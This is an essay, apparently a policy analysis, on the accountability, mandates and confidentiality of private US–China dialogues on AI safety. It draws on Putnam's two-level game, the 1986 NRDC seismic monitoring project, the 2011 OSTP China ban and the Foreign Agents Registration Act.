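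| Mechanism | IDAIS scientist | Company employee | Former official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Her university, unless she has retired | Her managers | Her current employer, if she has one |
| Supervisory | Authorities that regulate the non-profit behind IDAIS, indirectly | Governments that regulate her company, indirectly | Serving officials, if they sent her |
| Fiscal | IDAIS donors and research funders | Her company, if it pays for the trip | Donors to her think tank |
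| Legal | Courts and prosecutors | Courts and prosecutors, and her company under her contract | Courts and prosecutors, including over classified information |
| Market | Hardly anyone | Investors and customers | Consulting clients, if she has any |
| Peer | Other scientists and the organizers | Other companies and the organizers | Other former officials and the organizers |
| Reputational | The press and the public | The press and the public | The press, the public and any president who might appoint her |

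Few people have authority over the Western scientists in these dialogues. Geoffrey Hinton is a professor emeritus, so a dean could do little to punish him for a bad proposal. Donors could refuse to pay for another IDAIS meeting, but most signatories don't depend on IDAIS for their income.

Other scientists can do more, especially when they can check a claim. Grant and Keohane describe how Greenpeace accused Shell in 1995 of planning to sink a drilling rig with 5,000 tons of oil on board. Greenpeace later had to admit it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower figure. An organization that raises too many false alarms loses the trust of the press, its donors and other campaigners.

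IDAIS participants have made a claim that their peers can check. At their fifth meeting, in London in 2026, they warned that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). If that hasn't happened by the middle of 2027, other scientists can criticize the participants for the warning. Those scientists can do much less about what a participant told an official in private.

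As a dean at Tsinghua, Andrew Yao probably has more to fear from his superiors than Hinton does, but this gives the Chinese public no control over him. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* argues more generally that accountability mechanisms can be common in democratic societies without being democratic themselves.

A company employee answers most directly to her managers, who can fire her but will presumably judge her by what she did for the company. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object to conduct that benefits a firm at the expense of outsiders. Customers might object. OpenAI, which has a famous consumer product, probably has more to fear from them than Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses. But customers can't object to talks they haven't heard of, and the Geneva company talks stayed out of the news for nearly six months.

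A former official may no longer report to anyone in government, but she may want to work there again. Serving officials can stop taking her calls, and her duty to protect classified information continues after she leaves office. The executive branch therefore has a fair amount of power over her, while voters have almost none.

Participants in all three groups thus answer to somebody, but rarely to the people whom an AI disaster would harm. Those people can criticize them publicly if they learn what happened. Grant and Keohane accept that weak organizations can do little damage even when nobody formally holds them to account. They worry more about organizations with so much credibility that their own false claims hardly hurt them. Nobel laureates who warn about AI may have that kind of credibility.

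### Is a national mandate too narrow?

Even if Congress approved every American participant, people in Brazil would have no say. Grant and Keohane point out that democracy at home can make a government more responsive to its own citizens while working against the interests of everyone else. American voters might be happy with an incident channel through which Washington and Beijing warned only each other, even if a Brazilian hospital didn't learn about an AI-driven cyberattack until its computers failed. Relying on national mandates could also widen the gap between rich and poor countries, since rich countries are generally more democratic.

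Future people have even less say. Saward mentions theorists who want stewards or proxies to represent them, but somebody alive today would have to choose the stewards.

Giving a voice to everyone affected isn't a workable rule either. Grant and Keohane note that under this rule, anyone who buys gasoline could take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization. They also find no global public that could authorize anyone. In surveys in 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15% of respondents identified mainly with their continent or with the world as a whole. That share may have risen since, but no institution lets people vote as citizens of the world.

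In July 2026 the United Nations held a dialogue in Geneva, the first dedicated meeting on AI governance to bring together all its members, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the preparatory consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first (roughly, helping countries develop and manage AI themselves). Most other groups put safety first, as IDAIS does. If governments speak for their people, many of those people may want something different from what IDAIS participants say humanity needs. Even if governments don't, the other groups aren't obviously better guides to what people want, since they presumably chose to take part.

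Even if no national legislature can speak for everyone at risk, as defenders of IDAIS could argue, that doesn't entitle scientists who think about the whole world to do so. If Congress can't authorize a scientist to speak for Brazilians, she can't authorize herself either. She can point out that an incident channel would leave Brazilian hospitals exposed, and Brazilians can check whether she is right. But she would have to ask some Brazilians before saying that they would accept the channel.

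Montanaro argues in *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination* that claims made on people's behalf give them a chance to determine who they are by accepting or rejecting those claims. Brazilians have that chance if they hear about the claim in time, but future people never do. Future people are probably still better off with an advocate they can't dismiss than with none, because officials can easily neglect people nobody speaks for. But the advocate should be modest about what she says they want.

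### Which positions survive?

These objections rule out a general authorization requirement, which would cover too much ordinary speech and leave the public no better informed about the options that participants dropped. One can still defend a narrower requirement that anyone who in effect bargains for her country have a mandate from it. Whether this applies to a given participant depends on how much the other government believes she can deliver, which outsiders can rarely tell.

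Liberals can still argue that private participants need no mandate to advise officials, provided that the officials have real alternatives when they accept the advice. Cosmopolitans argue that national mandates are too narrow, and they are right that AI could harm people in other countries. But their argument supports a particular advocate only if the foreigners she speaks for can hear her claims and reject them.

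The most defensible position is that participants should be accountable in proportion to their role. Political Science Now's *Systemic Representation* presents research in which the democratic demands on unelected representatives similarly vary with their position in the political system. A professor who publishes an article about red lines owes the public little beyond honest work. If she tells a minister which red lines foreign experts will accept, she also owes an account of what she told him. That account will matter only if it reaches someone outside the dialogue who can penalize her for a bad answer.

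## When may private talks work around domestic politics?

Defenders of track-two dialogues often praise them for continuing when domestic politics stops official talks. Whether they deserve that praise depends on why the official talks stopped. Officials may not know what the other government would accept. They may fear political damage if voters see them talking to a rival. Or an elected body may have enacted a policy that rules out a deal. Private talks can get around all three, but citizens lose much more in some of these cases than in others.

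### Ignorance, embarrassment and enacted policy

Of the obstacles that private talks might remove, ignorance is the easiest to justify removing, because nobody voted for it and a government that learns what its rival would accept can still refuse the deal. In July 2026, Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, made a similar case for official AI talks, saying that talking is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She also mentioned finding out how to exploit Chinese vulnerabilities. The Chinese presumably listen for American ones too, so the knowledge isn't always harmless.

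Private talks can sometimes prevent a dangerous mistake. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, includes an interview with a former American policymaker who worked at the Pentagon in 2020. Some people in the Chinese military apparently feared that year that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. By the interviewee's account, Chinese officials raised the fear through track-two and track 1.5 dialogues, the message reached the Pentagon's leaders, and they called their counterparts to say that no attack was coming. If this one anonymous recollection is accurate, the private channel corrected an error without getting around anyone's policy.

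It is harder to say whether private talks may be used to spare officials embarrassment. An official who meets a Chinese delegation may look weak even if she concedes nothing, so private individuals meet the delegation instead. One defense is that voters who would punish the meeting might welcome its result. But officials' fear of voters is one of the main ways voters control them between elections, and perhaps an official who would lose support for exploring a deal with Beijing should lose it.

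A reasonable compromise is to let participants discuss ideas privately, provided that any official who later adopts one defends it in public and says where it came from. One exception is Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, which helped to end the Cuban missile crisis and which few people now wish he had announced. But Kennedy was an elected president in an emergency, and most AI dialogues concern matters that can wait for public debate.

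Enacted policy deserves the most respect because the voters' representatives chose it. Private participants may argue for repeal. They may also ask Chinese colleagues what Beijing would do if the law changed, since the answer could inform the debate at home. But they shouldn't help Beijing resist the law or hold out for its repeal. Doing so might also count as defeating a "measure" under the Logan Act. A president's stated preference carries less weight than a statute because it can change within weeks, as Trump's position on AI guardrails did in the autumn of 2026.

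High stakes can't settle who is entitled to ignore the legislature. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone may think no statute should stand in the way of preventing it, but opponents of a deal with China may also sincerely believe that they are preventing a catastrophe. People have broken laws for good reasons, but those we admire for it mostly acted openly and accepted the punishment. Their openness gave their fellow citizens a chance to reconsider the law, which a secret meeting doesn't do.

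### The two-level game

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described how domestic politics limits what negotiators can agree to. He compared a national leader to someone playing at two boards at once, with foreign leaders across one and legislators, agencies and interest groups around the other. The leader can't ignore either board, and a move that makes sense at one may be disastrous at the other.

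Putnam divided negotiation into Level I, where negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and Level II, where each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it. He called the set of all agreements that a side's constituents would approve its "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap. Both sides have to ratify the same text, so neither can amend it alone, and the constituents in effect vote yes or no. Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements over the Falkland Islands before 1982, but each was rejected in London or Buenos Aires for domestic reasons. Putnam thought war became virtually inevitable once it was clear their win-sets didn't overlap.

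Ratification in this sense doesn't require a formal vote. A trade union ratifies an austerity program if its members cooperate, and public opinion can block a deal that no legislature has considered. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to trade arms for hostages in the 1980s, but their negotiations collapsed as soon as the public found out. The ratifiers don't have to be democratic either. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. China's leaders today must satisfy groups such as officials, generals and state companies, but not voters. The complaint that private talks bypass democracy therefore applies much more to the American side of a US–China dialogue than to the Chinese side.

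Putnam also showed that going around domestic opponents is sometimes proper. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil. Some of Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's own officials privately wanted the stimulus but expected to lose the argument at home. Schmidt, who also favored it, "let himself be pushed" by foreigners. American negotiators occasionally asked other governments to press the United States harder on oil. Opponents in Congress kept blocking decontrol, and Carter eventually lifted the controls using his administrative powers. This was rather devious, but the people doing it held office, they made the promise publicly, and voters could judge Carter for it in 1980.

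### An example with numbers

Suppose the United States and China are considering a treaty that limits the training of very powerful AI models, and they mainly disagree about verification. We can put verification on a scale from 0, where each government takes the other's word, to 10, where foreign inspectors may enter any data center at any time. The Senate would approve anything from 4 to 8, since inspectors would miss too much below 4 and companies would lose too many secrets above 8. China's leaders would accept anything from 0 to 5.

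A treaty is possible at 4 or 5, but neither government knows it. The Americans think China would never go above 2, and the Chinese think the Senate would insist on at least 7.

| Situation | The Senate accepts | China's leaders accept | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts at first | 4–8 | 0–5 | 4–5 |
| What American officials believe | 4–8 | 0–2 | None |
| What Chinese officials believe | 7–8 | 0–5 | None |
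| The facts after a scandal | 7–8 | 0–5 | None |

At a private meeting, a well-connected Chinese professor says that Beijing could live with 5, and a former Senate aide says that a treaty at 4 might pass. They report home, officials test the idea in formal talks, and the Senate votes on the result. The private meeting gives each side a better idea of what the other could accept, but officials and the Senate still make the decisions. The meeting is valuable because negotiators are uncertain about the win-sets. Putnam noted that if they knew the win-sets for certain, they would never submit an agreement that their constituents would reject.

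If the Americans would have preferred 5, however, the aide weakened their position at the meeting, because Chinese negotiators who know that 4 can pass have no reason to offer more. The familiar line "I could never get it accepted at home", which Putnam quoted, is convincing only while the other side can't check it. The professor may also be bluffing. Perhaps Beijing could accept 6, and someone told him to say that 5 was the limit.

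Now suppose that investigators catch a Chinese company hiding a data center, and senators raise their minimum to 7. The Chinese maximum is still 5. The same private group meets again and settles on 6, which everyone in the room considers fair but which is too weak for the Senate and too intrusive for Beijing. More meetings won't help unless the senators lower their minimum or Beijing raises its maximum.

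The participants can still design a device that catches as many violations with less intrusion, or go home and try to persuade senators in public. Both would change what the ratifiers think of the deal, while leaving them free to reject it. It would be wrong to write a text so vague that the Americans read it as level 7 and the Chinese as level 5. The participants might also advise both governments to announce level 6 in a joint statement that the Senate never votes on. That may well be legal, but it works around the senators whose consent was missing. It may also fail, since Congress could refuse to pay for the inspections. Putnam called it "involuntary defection" when a government breaks its promise because it can't get enough support at home.

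In practice, participants have to estimate the ranges, and they may see an overlap because they want one. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 7 former US officials and 6 people involved in track-two work on AI safety to rate twelve topics for official talks in 2026. The two groups broadly agreed that the topics were valuable. But the former officials thought only two had a better-than-even chance of leading to a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The track-two group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. This is weak evidence, because there were only 13 respondents, mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, and the officials may just be weary after years of bad meetings. Still, a government told that a deal is possible should ask whether the optimism comes from the Chinese side or from the participants reporting it.

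### A hedge against elections

Founders Pledge makes two arguments for track two that bear on domestic politics. It isn't neutral, since it has made or advised on grants to several dialogues, including $100,000 for the Brookings AI dialogue, but it states the arguments more precisely than most.

The first is that private talks hedge against changes of government. In Founders Pledge's example, official and private talks make good progress for two years, and then the president loses an election to someone with no interest in the talks. The official talks stop, but the technology keeps advancing. The private dialogue continues and perhaps takes in political appointees who have just lost their jobs. When the other party returns four years later, its diplomats don't have to start again. Founders Pledge compares this to a shadow cabinet, the team of opposition politicians in some parliamentary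 systems who prepare to take over ministries.

It also argues that private experts provide a "diplomatic subsidy". The phrase adapts a theory of lobbying, in which lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them by doing some of the legislators' work. Diplomats lack time, money and technical staff, so outsiders can work out the details of a possible agreement for them. This seems right for a subject as technical as AI.

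But the charity also lists cases where dialogue with "the enemy" is politically impossible as a reason for the subsidy. If a diplomat would hold a meeting but has no time, an expert who holds it for her is helping to carry out the government's policy. If her government has decided against talking, though, the expert may be replacing its policy with another.

The hedge has a similar weakness. Suppose a new president won partly by campaigning against the talks, but the defeated president's appointees keep meeting the Chinese participants and mention that their party will probably be back in four years. Beijing then has a reason to wait. The Federalists made the same complaint about George Logan's trip to France. Unlike these appointees, shadow ministers usually sit in parliament, where they criticize the government directly and voters can remove them. Only the organizers can remove a former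 appointee from a private dialogue.

A party that loses an election is entitled to keep its opinions, contacts and notes, but not to keep its old promises alive with a foreign government after voters have rejected them. Everybody benefits if the next government inherits a good glossary and a list of responsive contacts. One practical test is whether the participants would speak the same way if the new administration sent someone to listen. Founders Pledge recommends telling governments about the talks, which helps. It also recommends bringing in right-leaning participants, because some dialogues seem to have a slight liberal bias. Conservatives would make the group better at predicting what the Senate would ratify, too.

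### The 1986 agreement to monitor nuclear tests

On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. The Reagan administration was refusing to halt nuclear tests, partly because it said nobody could verify a ban, according to a news report from the time, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. NRDC wanted to show that verification was not an obstacle.

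*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reports that American university scientists set up the first station near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan on 9 July. By November, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), surface seismometers had been running since late summer at three places around the site, and the Soviets had almost finished building permanent stations. NRDC planned to put more sensitive instruments there in boreholes 300 feet deep, and expected them to detect explosions on the test site as small as a few tons, when the treaty limit for a test was 150,000 tons. For the American half of the project, NRDC's seismologists were studying about eight possible sites in Nevada and California.

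The administration didn't openly oppose the agreement but doubted that it would lead to a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticized the agreement. NRDC consulted the State Department often, offered to hand the project over to the government, and said it received some quiet encouragement from inside the executive branch.

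The administration mainly used visas as leverage. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American sites only if they also watched a nuclear test in Nevada and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American device for measuring large explosions. NRDC believed the administration was trying to advance its own priority, better verification of a 1974 treaty that limited the size of tests but didn't ban them. The Soviets replied that seismologists were the wrong delegation for this. They still planned to come to the United States in November, without visiting the sites.

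Congress took more interest. NRDC briefed members and their staff, and several moderates, including Representative Les Aspin, thought the project might signal a real change in Soviet attitudes to verification. On 8 August the House voted to cut off money for one year for all but the smallest nuclear tests, the first time it had adopted a binding moratorium. NRDC credited its project with this vote, though it had an obvious interest in claiming credit. House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision just before Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Iceland that October.

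Critics could fairly say that NRDC was running its own foreign policy. It expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year on a project that undercut the president's case for testing, and its partner was an arm of a rival state. The Soviet leadership endorsed the agreement in a decision dated 9 July, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), and told its foreign ministry to inform the Americans. The Soviet Union had suspended its own tests, so it could expect good publicity. One of the American seismologists said in the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives beyond science, and that he wanted to distance himself from any political leanings NRDC had.

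The evidence was also narrower than the project's aim. Stations around a known test site can't rule out a secret test elsewhere in a country as large as the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that in July the Soviet government still hadn't decided whether the Americans could monitor its tests once the suspension ended.

Even so, the project did more to inform democratic debate than to bypass it. People had only been able to guess whether Moscow would allow American instruments near its test site. NRDC showed that it would, which was useful to both supporters and opponents of a test ban. NRDC worked in public, with dozens of news stories and talks to citizens' groups. It told the administration what it was doing, and the administration kept control of the visas. The agreement itself did not stop any American test. Only Congress could cut off the money, and in the end it chose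 not to. The project would look much less democratic if NRDC had kept the agreement secret or promised Moscow a vote in the House.

The Los Angeles Times noted in its editorial *It's Encouraging* that Moscow approved the project shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. The project at least didn't prevent the official talks, though the timing doesn't show that it caused them.

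### Congress's 2011 ban on science-office contacts

In 1986, no statute prohibited what NRDC did. In April 2011, Congress passed and President Obama signed a spending law that forbade NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to use their money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China". Representative Frank Wolf, who wrote the provision, opposed cooperation because of China's human-rights abuses and wanted Congress to authorize any contact first, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China*.

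Three weeks later the office's director, John Holdren, met China's science minister in Washington. Over five days in May he discussed innovation policy and climate science with Chinese officials and hosted a dinner for them. In *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Armstrong (2011), a lawyer at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), testified that the office put the total cost at about $3,500, including staff time. Though the sum was small, the dispute was over who controls contact with a foreign power.

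The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (19 September 2011) concluded that the Constitution gives the president alone the power to decide when to hold diplomatic talks, what to discuss and whom to send, and that Congress can't take this power away by attaching conditions to funding. Even small gifts and meals for visiting Chinese delegations could fall under this power. Congress could still restrict work that wasn't diplomatic. For example, it could refuse to pay for a conference where American companies planned how to meet energy targets, even if the targets came from an agreement with China.

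GAO, which audits spending for Congress, reached the opposite conclusion on 11 October. It found that the office had broken the spending restriction and therefore the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress hasn't made available. The office didn't deny doing what the restriction prohibited, but argued that the restriction was unconstitutional. GAO said that only courts could decide that, and that it would apply the law as written until a court ruled on it.

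Each institution thus favored the branch it serves, but they answered different questions. GAO asked whether Holdren's office had done what the statute prohibited, and the Justice Department asked whether Congress had the power to prohibit it. GAO knew of no court that had reviewed the provision. At a House hearing in November, the chairman called efforts to engage China on technology "not just naive but dangerous" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2011). Holdren testified that the Justice Department had advised him to defy the provision, according to Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP*. Even without a court ruling, Congress could still punish his office by cutting its budget.

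The restriction covered money appropriated to two agencies, so a university scientist who met the same minister at her own expense would not have violated it. She wouldn't have been working around it either, as long as she went for her own reasons, because Congress had limited only the two agencies.

It would be different if the White House had asked her to go because Holdren couldn't. She would have complied with the wording of the law but defeated its purpose, which was to make officials ask Congress first. The Justice Department's opinion makes such a case plausible. Holdren's office supported a working group of experts from American and Chinese businesses and universities, with no government officials in it. The department concluded that support for such a group fell within the president's exclusive power if the group supplied information that diplomats needed. On that reading, a president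 could keep a contact going through private experts after Congress had tried to end it.

If the president and Congress disagree, a private expert can't decide which to follow by deferring to "the voters", because they elected both. She can at least refuse to help one branch hide the contact from the other. If the White House wants her to go in Holdren's place, it should tell Wolf's subcommittee, which can then object, change the law or cut the budget.

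### Chips for safety

Singer wants Washington to refuse a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Such a bargain tests all these distinctions. The United States rejected one in 2024, but the subject is likely to come up again whenever Americans ask China for restraint.

In the earlier example, the Senate wanted at least 7 on the verification scale after the scandal, and Beijing would go no higher than 5. If Beijing would accept 7 in exchange for being able to buy advanced chips, an agreement on verification looks possible, but the United States would have to give up export controls that serve other purposes, such as limiting China's military. The senators who asked for level 7 never said they would give up the controls to get it. They would have to judge the whole package, and many might prefer no deal.

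Private participants can reasonably try to reduce this ignorance by asking which safety measures China would offer and how anyone would check them. The answers would be useful even to people who agree with Singer, because opponents would have a stronger case if Beijing offered only promises that nobody could verify. Kimmel gives a discouraging precedent from 2015, when the two governments agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets if the intent was to help their companies compete. The agreement was short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A promise to develop AI "safely" could easily fail in the same way, and the United States couldn't take back chips it had already delivered.

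Officials may also be too embarrassed to explore a deal that would send chips to China, since rivals would accuse them of selling national security. Private experts could hold the first conversation, but the risk of misleading the Chinese is unusually high. A former official who discusses chips in detail may seem to have permission to offer them. She should say plainly that she has no such permission, and tell the administration afterwards what she said and heard. If the administration then wants the deal, it should defend it publicly before any chips leave the country.

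Export controls on chips are enacted policy. Congress authorized them by statute, and the Commerce Department writes the detailed rules. A president can loosen many of the rules without a new law, which may tempt people to think anyone can bargain with them. American experts may argue at home for loosening the controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures. But if they advised Beijing to withhold those measures until Washington gave way, they would delay precautions that might protect everyone, including the Chinese. If one of these experts works for a company that sells chips, the other participants should know.

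Kimmel advises leaving export controls to the economic channels where the two governments already discuss them. This is sensible for safety experts, who rarely know how much a chip would help the Chinese military, but it is harder to follow now that the official AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. If Chinese colleagues ask an American participant about exchanging looser export controls for safety measures, she can still say that she has no authority to offer that, and then ask which measures China would adopt without such an exchange.

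## What oversight could candid talks bear?

An American expert may tell Chinese colleagues that she can't offer them chips, or hint that she can. Outsiders have trouble finding out which, because the confidentiality that lets her ask frank questions also covers what she says. Some kinds of oversight would destroy that confidentiality, but others concern facts that nobody needs to hide to speak freely, such as who paid for the flights.

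### Why participants want closed doors

Sarah Beran said in KPBS's report that both sides need confidence that a dialogue is a "safe space to talk about issues". A Chinese engineer might want to ask, for example, whether foreign inspectors could check a data center without seeing the models inside it. If a newspaper might print the question under her name, she probably won't ask it, and the group won't learn whether the idea works.

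Speaking candidly is riskier for Chinese participants than for Americans. An American who suggests a foolish idea may be embarrassed or lose a chance at a government job. A Chinese engineer may need permission for her next trip, and an official could take a question she asks as an offer to let foreigners into a sensitive site. Confidentiality protects her only partly, since she or a colleague may have to report to the authorities.

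Research on politicians supports the general case for privacy. *Deliberative Negotiation* (Warren, Mansbridge and colleagues, 2016), a chapter on how democracies reach compromises, says closed-door meetings can make negotiation more effective. It cites a study of the Swiss parliament, whose members showed signs of listening to each other far more often in closed sessions than in open ones. Another study found that lobbyists made more openly selfish arguments in letters the public could read, presumably because their own members could read them too.

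Track-two participants don't need to impress voters, so meeting privately may matter less to a Berkeley professor than to a senator. It probably matters more to the professor's Chinese colleagues, whose most important audience is their own government.

### What closed doors can hide

Confidentiality can also hide a conflict of interest. If a consultant argues in private for looser export controls, nobody outside the meeting can ask whether a chip company pays her.

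Secrecy can also keep out people who will later have to live with the result. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, studied secret official talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. The negotiators could commit their leaders, so these talks were not track two, but he notes that a secret track-two effort becomes a back channel if its participants acquire an official mandate. In 1993, secret talks near Oslo produced an agreement while the official delegations in Washington were making no progress. The negotiators had left out the Israeli military, whose leaders then took a harder line in the next round, according to a Palestinian negotiator. Israeli settlers and the Islamist movement Hamas were also excluded, and they mobilized against the process.

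Uri Savir, one of the Israeli negotiators, later said that relying on secret channels had led to "a detachment from public opinion". Wanis-St. John concludes that secrecy helps negotiators reach an early breakthrough but makes later agreements harder to carry out. He advises leaders to use secrecy early, then gradually reduce it while they build public support. Pruitt (2008) warns that back channels can produce "flimsy agreements" with too narrow a base unless negotiators take the time to build a broad coalition.

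The comparison with AI has limits. Israelis and Palestinians were fighting over land, and Hamas is unlikely to have accepted the Oslo agreement even if it had been invited to the talks. But a milder version of the problem could easily arise with AI. Export-control officials who first hear of a proposal when it is finished have had no chance to improve it and have some reason to look for faults.

Secrecy can also make those faults look worse. Critics may react more strongly to an agreement if they believe the process was unfair, according to *The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. The companies that went to Geneva in 2023 might have avoided some suspicion with a one-page announcement.

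### What has to stay secret?

Warren and colleagues distinguish between transparency about a process, which means access to what negotiators said to each other, and transparency about the reasons for its result. They think the second is often enough. But citizens should first have had a chance to debate and accept the secrecy, or have good grounds to trust their representatives. The negotiators should also take account of everyone the negotiation affects, and afterwards explain the result well enough for citizens to judge it.

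Track-two dialogues do badly on trust and representation, since citizens have no representatives there and many of the people affected are absent. The participants can't enact anything, so they have a lower standard to meet, but that standard should rise if officials come to rely on their drafts. Organizers could meet the other two conditions fairly easily by publishing their confidentiality rules, with reasons, and explaining each recommendation along with the best arguments against it.

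However, a published explanation may not be the real one. The experts in the earlier example, who dropped the idea of telling the public about AI incidents, could say they wanted to avoid panic. Readers would be more likely to spot the real reason if they knew the group included company staff.

Candor depends most on keeping secret who said what. The Chatham House Rule does this, but it also keeps secret who attended. Participants who traveled with official approval gain little from having their attendance hidden, because the government most able to punish them already knows they went. A few may still need that protection, for example if nationalists at home would attack them for meeting Americans.

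A meeting seldom needs to stay secret once it is over. Announcing it beforehand could lead a government to cancel it, and in a military crisis even a later announcement could do harm, but the organizers of a yearly workshop on AI safety have no such reason to keep it secret afterward. They can also name their funders, because hiding them doesn't make anyone speak more frankly. Conclusions should stay private while participants are still changing their minds. Once participants hand them to officials, they are trying to influence policy, and the public should be able to read the conclusions too, except for details that would help an attacker.

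### Measures short of a transcript

Publishing the names of funders and delegates would harm candor the least. It would show who had access and who paid for it. When organizers withhold a name, they could give the person's institution and the reason instead. Organizers can publish names without anyone's permission, and funders can make publication a condition of a grant. Congress would find it harder to require this of everyone. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors to the state, even in confidence, because it burdened freedom of association without a good enough reason.

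A list of delegates doesn't reveal every conflict of interest. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) lists among its delegates the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association and an executive of NSIG, a Chinese group that makes silicon wafers. Their industry has a stake in the agreement's advice on chip controls. Readers can see that interest from the job titles, but job titles don't show what shares a professor owns or who a former ambassador's clients are.

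A one-page declaration from each participant would list employers, clients, grants and large investments, much like the disclosure forms that medical journals ask authors to complete. Chinese participants could add their government and Party posts. Organizers would have to ask for the declarations, and officials could also refuse advice from people who hadn't completed one. Some former officials have promised their clients confidentiality and would stay away. Losing them would be a drawback, but people who can't disclose who pays them are poor choices to advise two governments on trade.

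Recusal goes further. An employee of an AI company could explain how a safety test works, answer questions, and leave before the group drafts recommendations on chips or market access. The public would learn nothing new, but would have less reason to distrust the recommendations. Recusal is hard to apply strictly because many safety rules, such as limits on releasing model weights, also affect companies' business. The National Committee's delegates wanted more company involvement because they feared government-only talks would lose touch with the industry. An organizer can involve companies for that reason and still keep them from helping to write recommendations that affect their sales.

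Briefing legislators would address the worry about options that participants drop in private. After each round, the organizers could spend an hour taking congressional staff from both parties through the options the group considered and its reasons for rejecting some. There is some demand for this. In September 2026, three senior members led 26 House Democrats in urging AI diplomacy with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). But briefing only Democrats would make the dialogue look like one party's project. Another good reason to brief Republicans is that those who suspect Chinese influence would ask harder questions.

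Congress can invite the organizers of a dialogue to brief it, and a committee can subpoena them if they refuse. The main risk of a briefing is a leak. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in debate, so nobody can guarantee that they will keep a secret. The organizers should therefore leave out who said what, and tell the Chinese participants beforehand that Congress will hear a summary. The organizers also shouldn't present a briefing as approval, since listening to one doesn't mean agreeing to anything.

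Organizers could also admit critics to the talks, such as a supporter of strict export controls or a civil-liberties lawyer. Critics can find weaknesses in a draft before it reaches officials, but they would slow the discussion, and one who wanted the talks to fail could leak it. Chinese hosts might also refuse to host them. An alternative with fewer drawbacks is to show critics at home the draft before anyone signs it and publish their objections alongside the final text. Funders could require this, and any official who receives the text could ask to see the objections.

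Releasing records after a delay would reveal the most, but it would take years. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. Warren and colleagues think political negotiators may need a delay as long as their careers, because otherwise they will speak as they would in public. A Chinese scholar might need even longer, since the same party could still be in power when the records came out.

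An archive that promises to keep records of these talks sealed may be unable to do so. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep them sealed until the speakers died. Police there wanted some of the tapes for a murder investigation, and American courts made the college hand over part of the collection. A safer record would list the options and arguments without naming the speakers. Historians would learn less from it than they have from the Pugwash founders' letters, but it would still show what the participants had rejected. Organizers and funders could start keeping such records now.

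### Registration laws and their gaps

Legislators who worry about hidden foreign influence often turn to registration laws. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires people who do political work in the United States for a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department and disclose their activities and payments. Foreign governments and universities both count as foreign principals. The law covers people who act at a foreign principal's request, and its wording extends to those the principal finances "in whole or in major part", according to The NonProfit Times' *House Seeks Explanation on NRDC, China Connection*.

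Suppose a Tsinghua professor asks an American colleague to recommend joint safety tests to a Senate committee, and she does. She could conceivably be an agent, even if unpaid. But a casual suggestion is probably not enough, because a federal appeals court held in 1982 that a "request" under the law falls somewhere between a command and a plea. Her case for not registering is even stronger if she would have made the recommendation anyway.

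FARA exempts people who engage only in genuine academic or scientific work. But the Justice Department's rules deny the exemption to anyone who also engages in political activities, which include trying to change American policy. A scientist who only compares test methods with Chinese colleagues would be exempt, though she probably wouldn't count as an agent anyway. She would lose the exemption if she lobbied Washington for a policy at their request, and that is when the public would most want to know about the relationship.

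The bigger gap is that registration under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) depends on whom a person acts for, so an American who acts on her own initiative doesn't have to register, however much influence she has. An American AI company that sends an employee to a dialogue isn't a foreign principal, so FARA doesn't make the employee disclose the company's commercial interests. Because the law covers activities within the United States, it also reveals little about a meeting in Geneva or Beijing.

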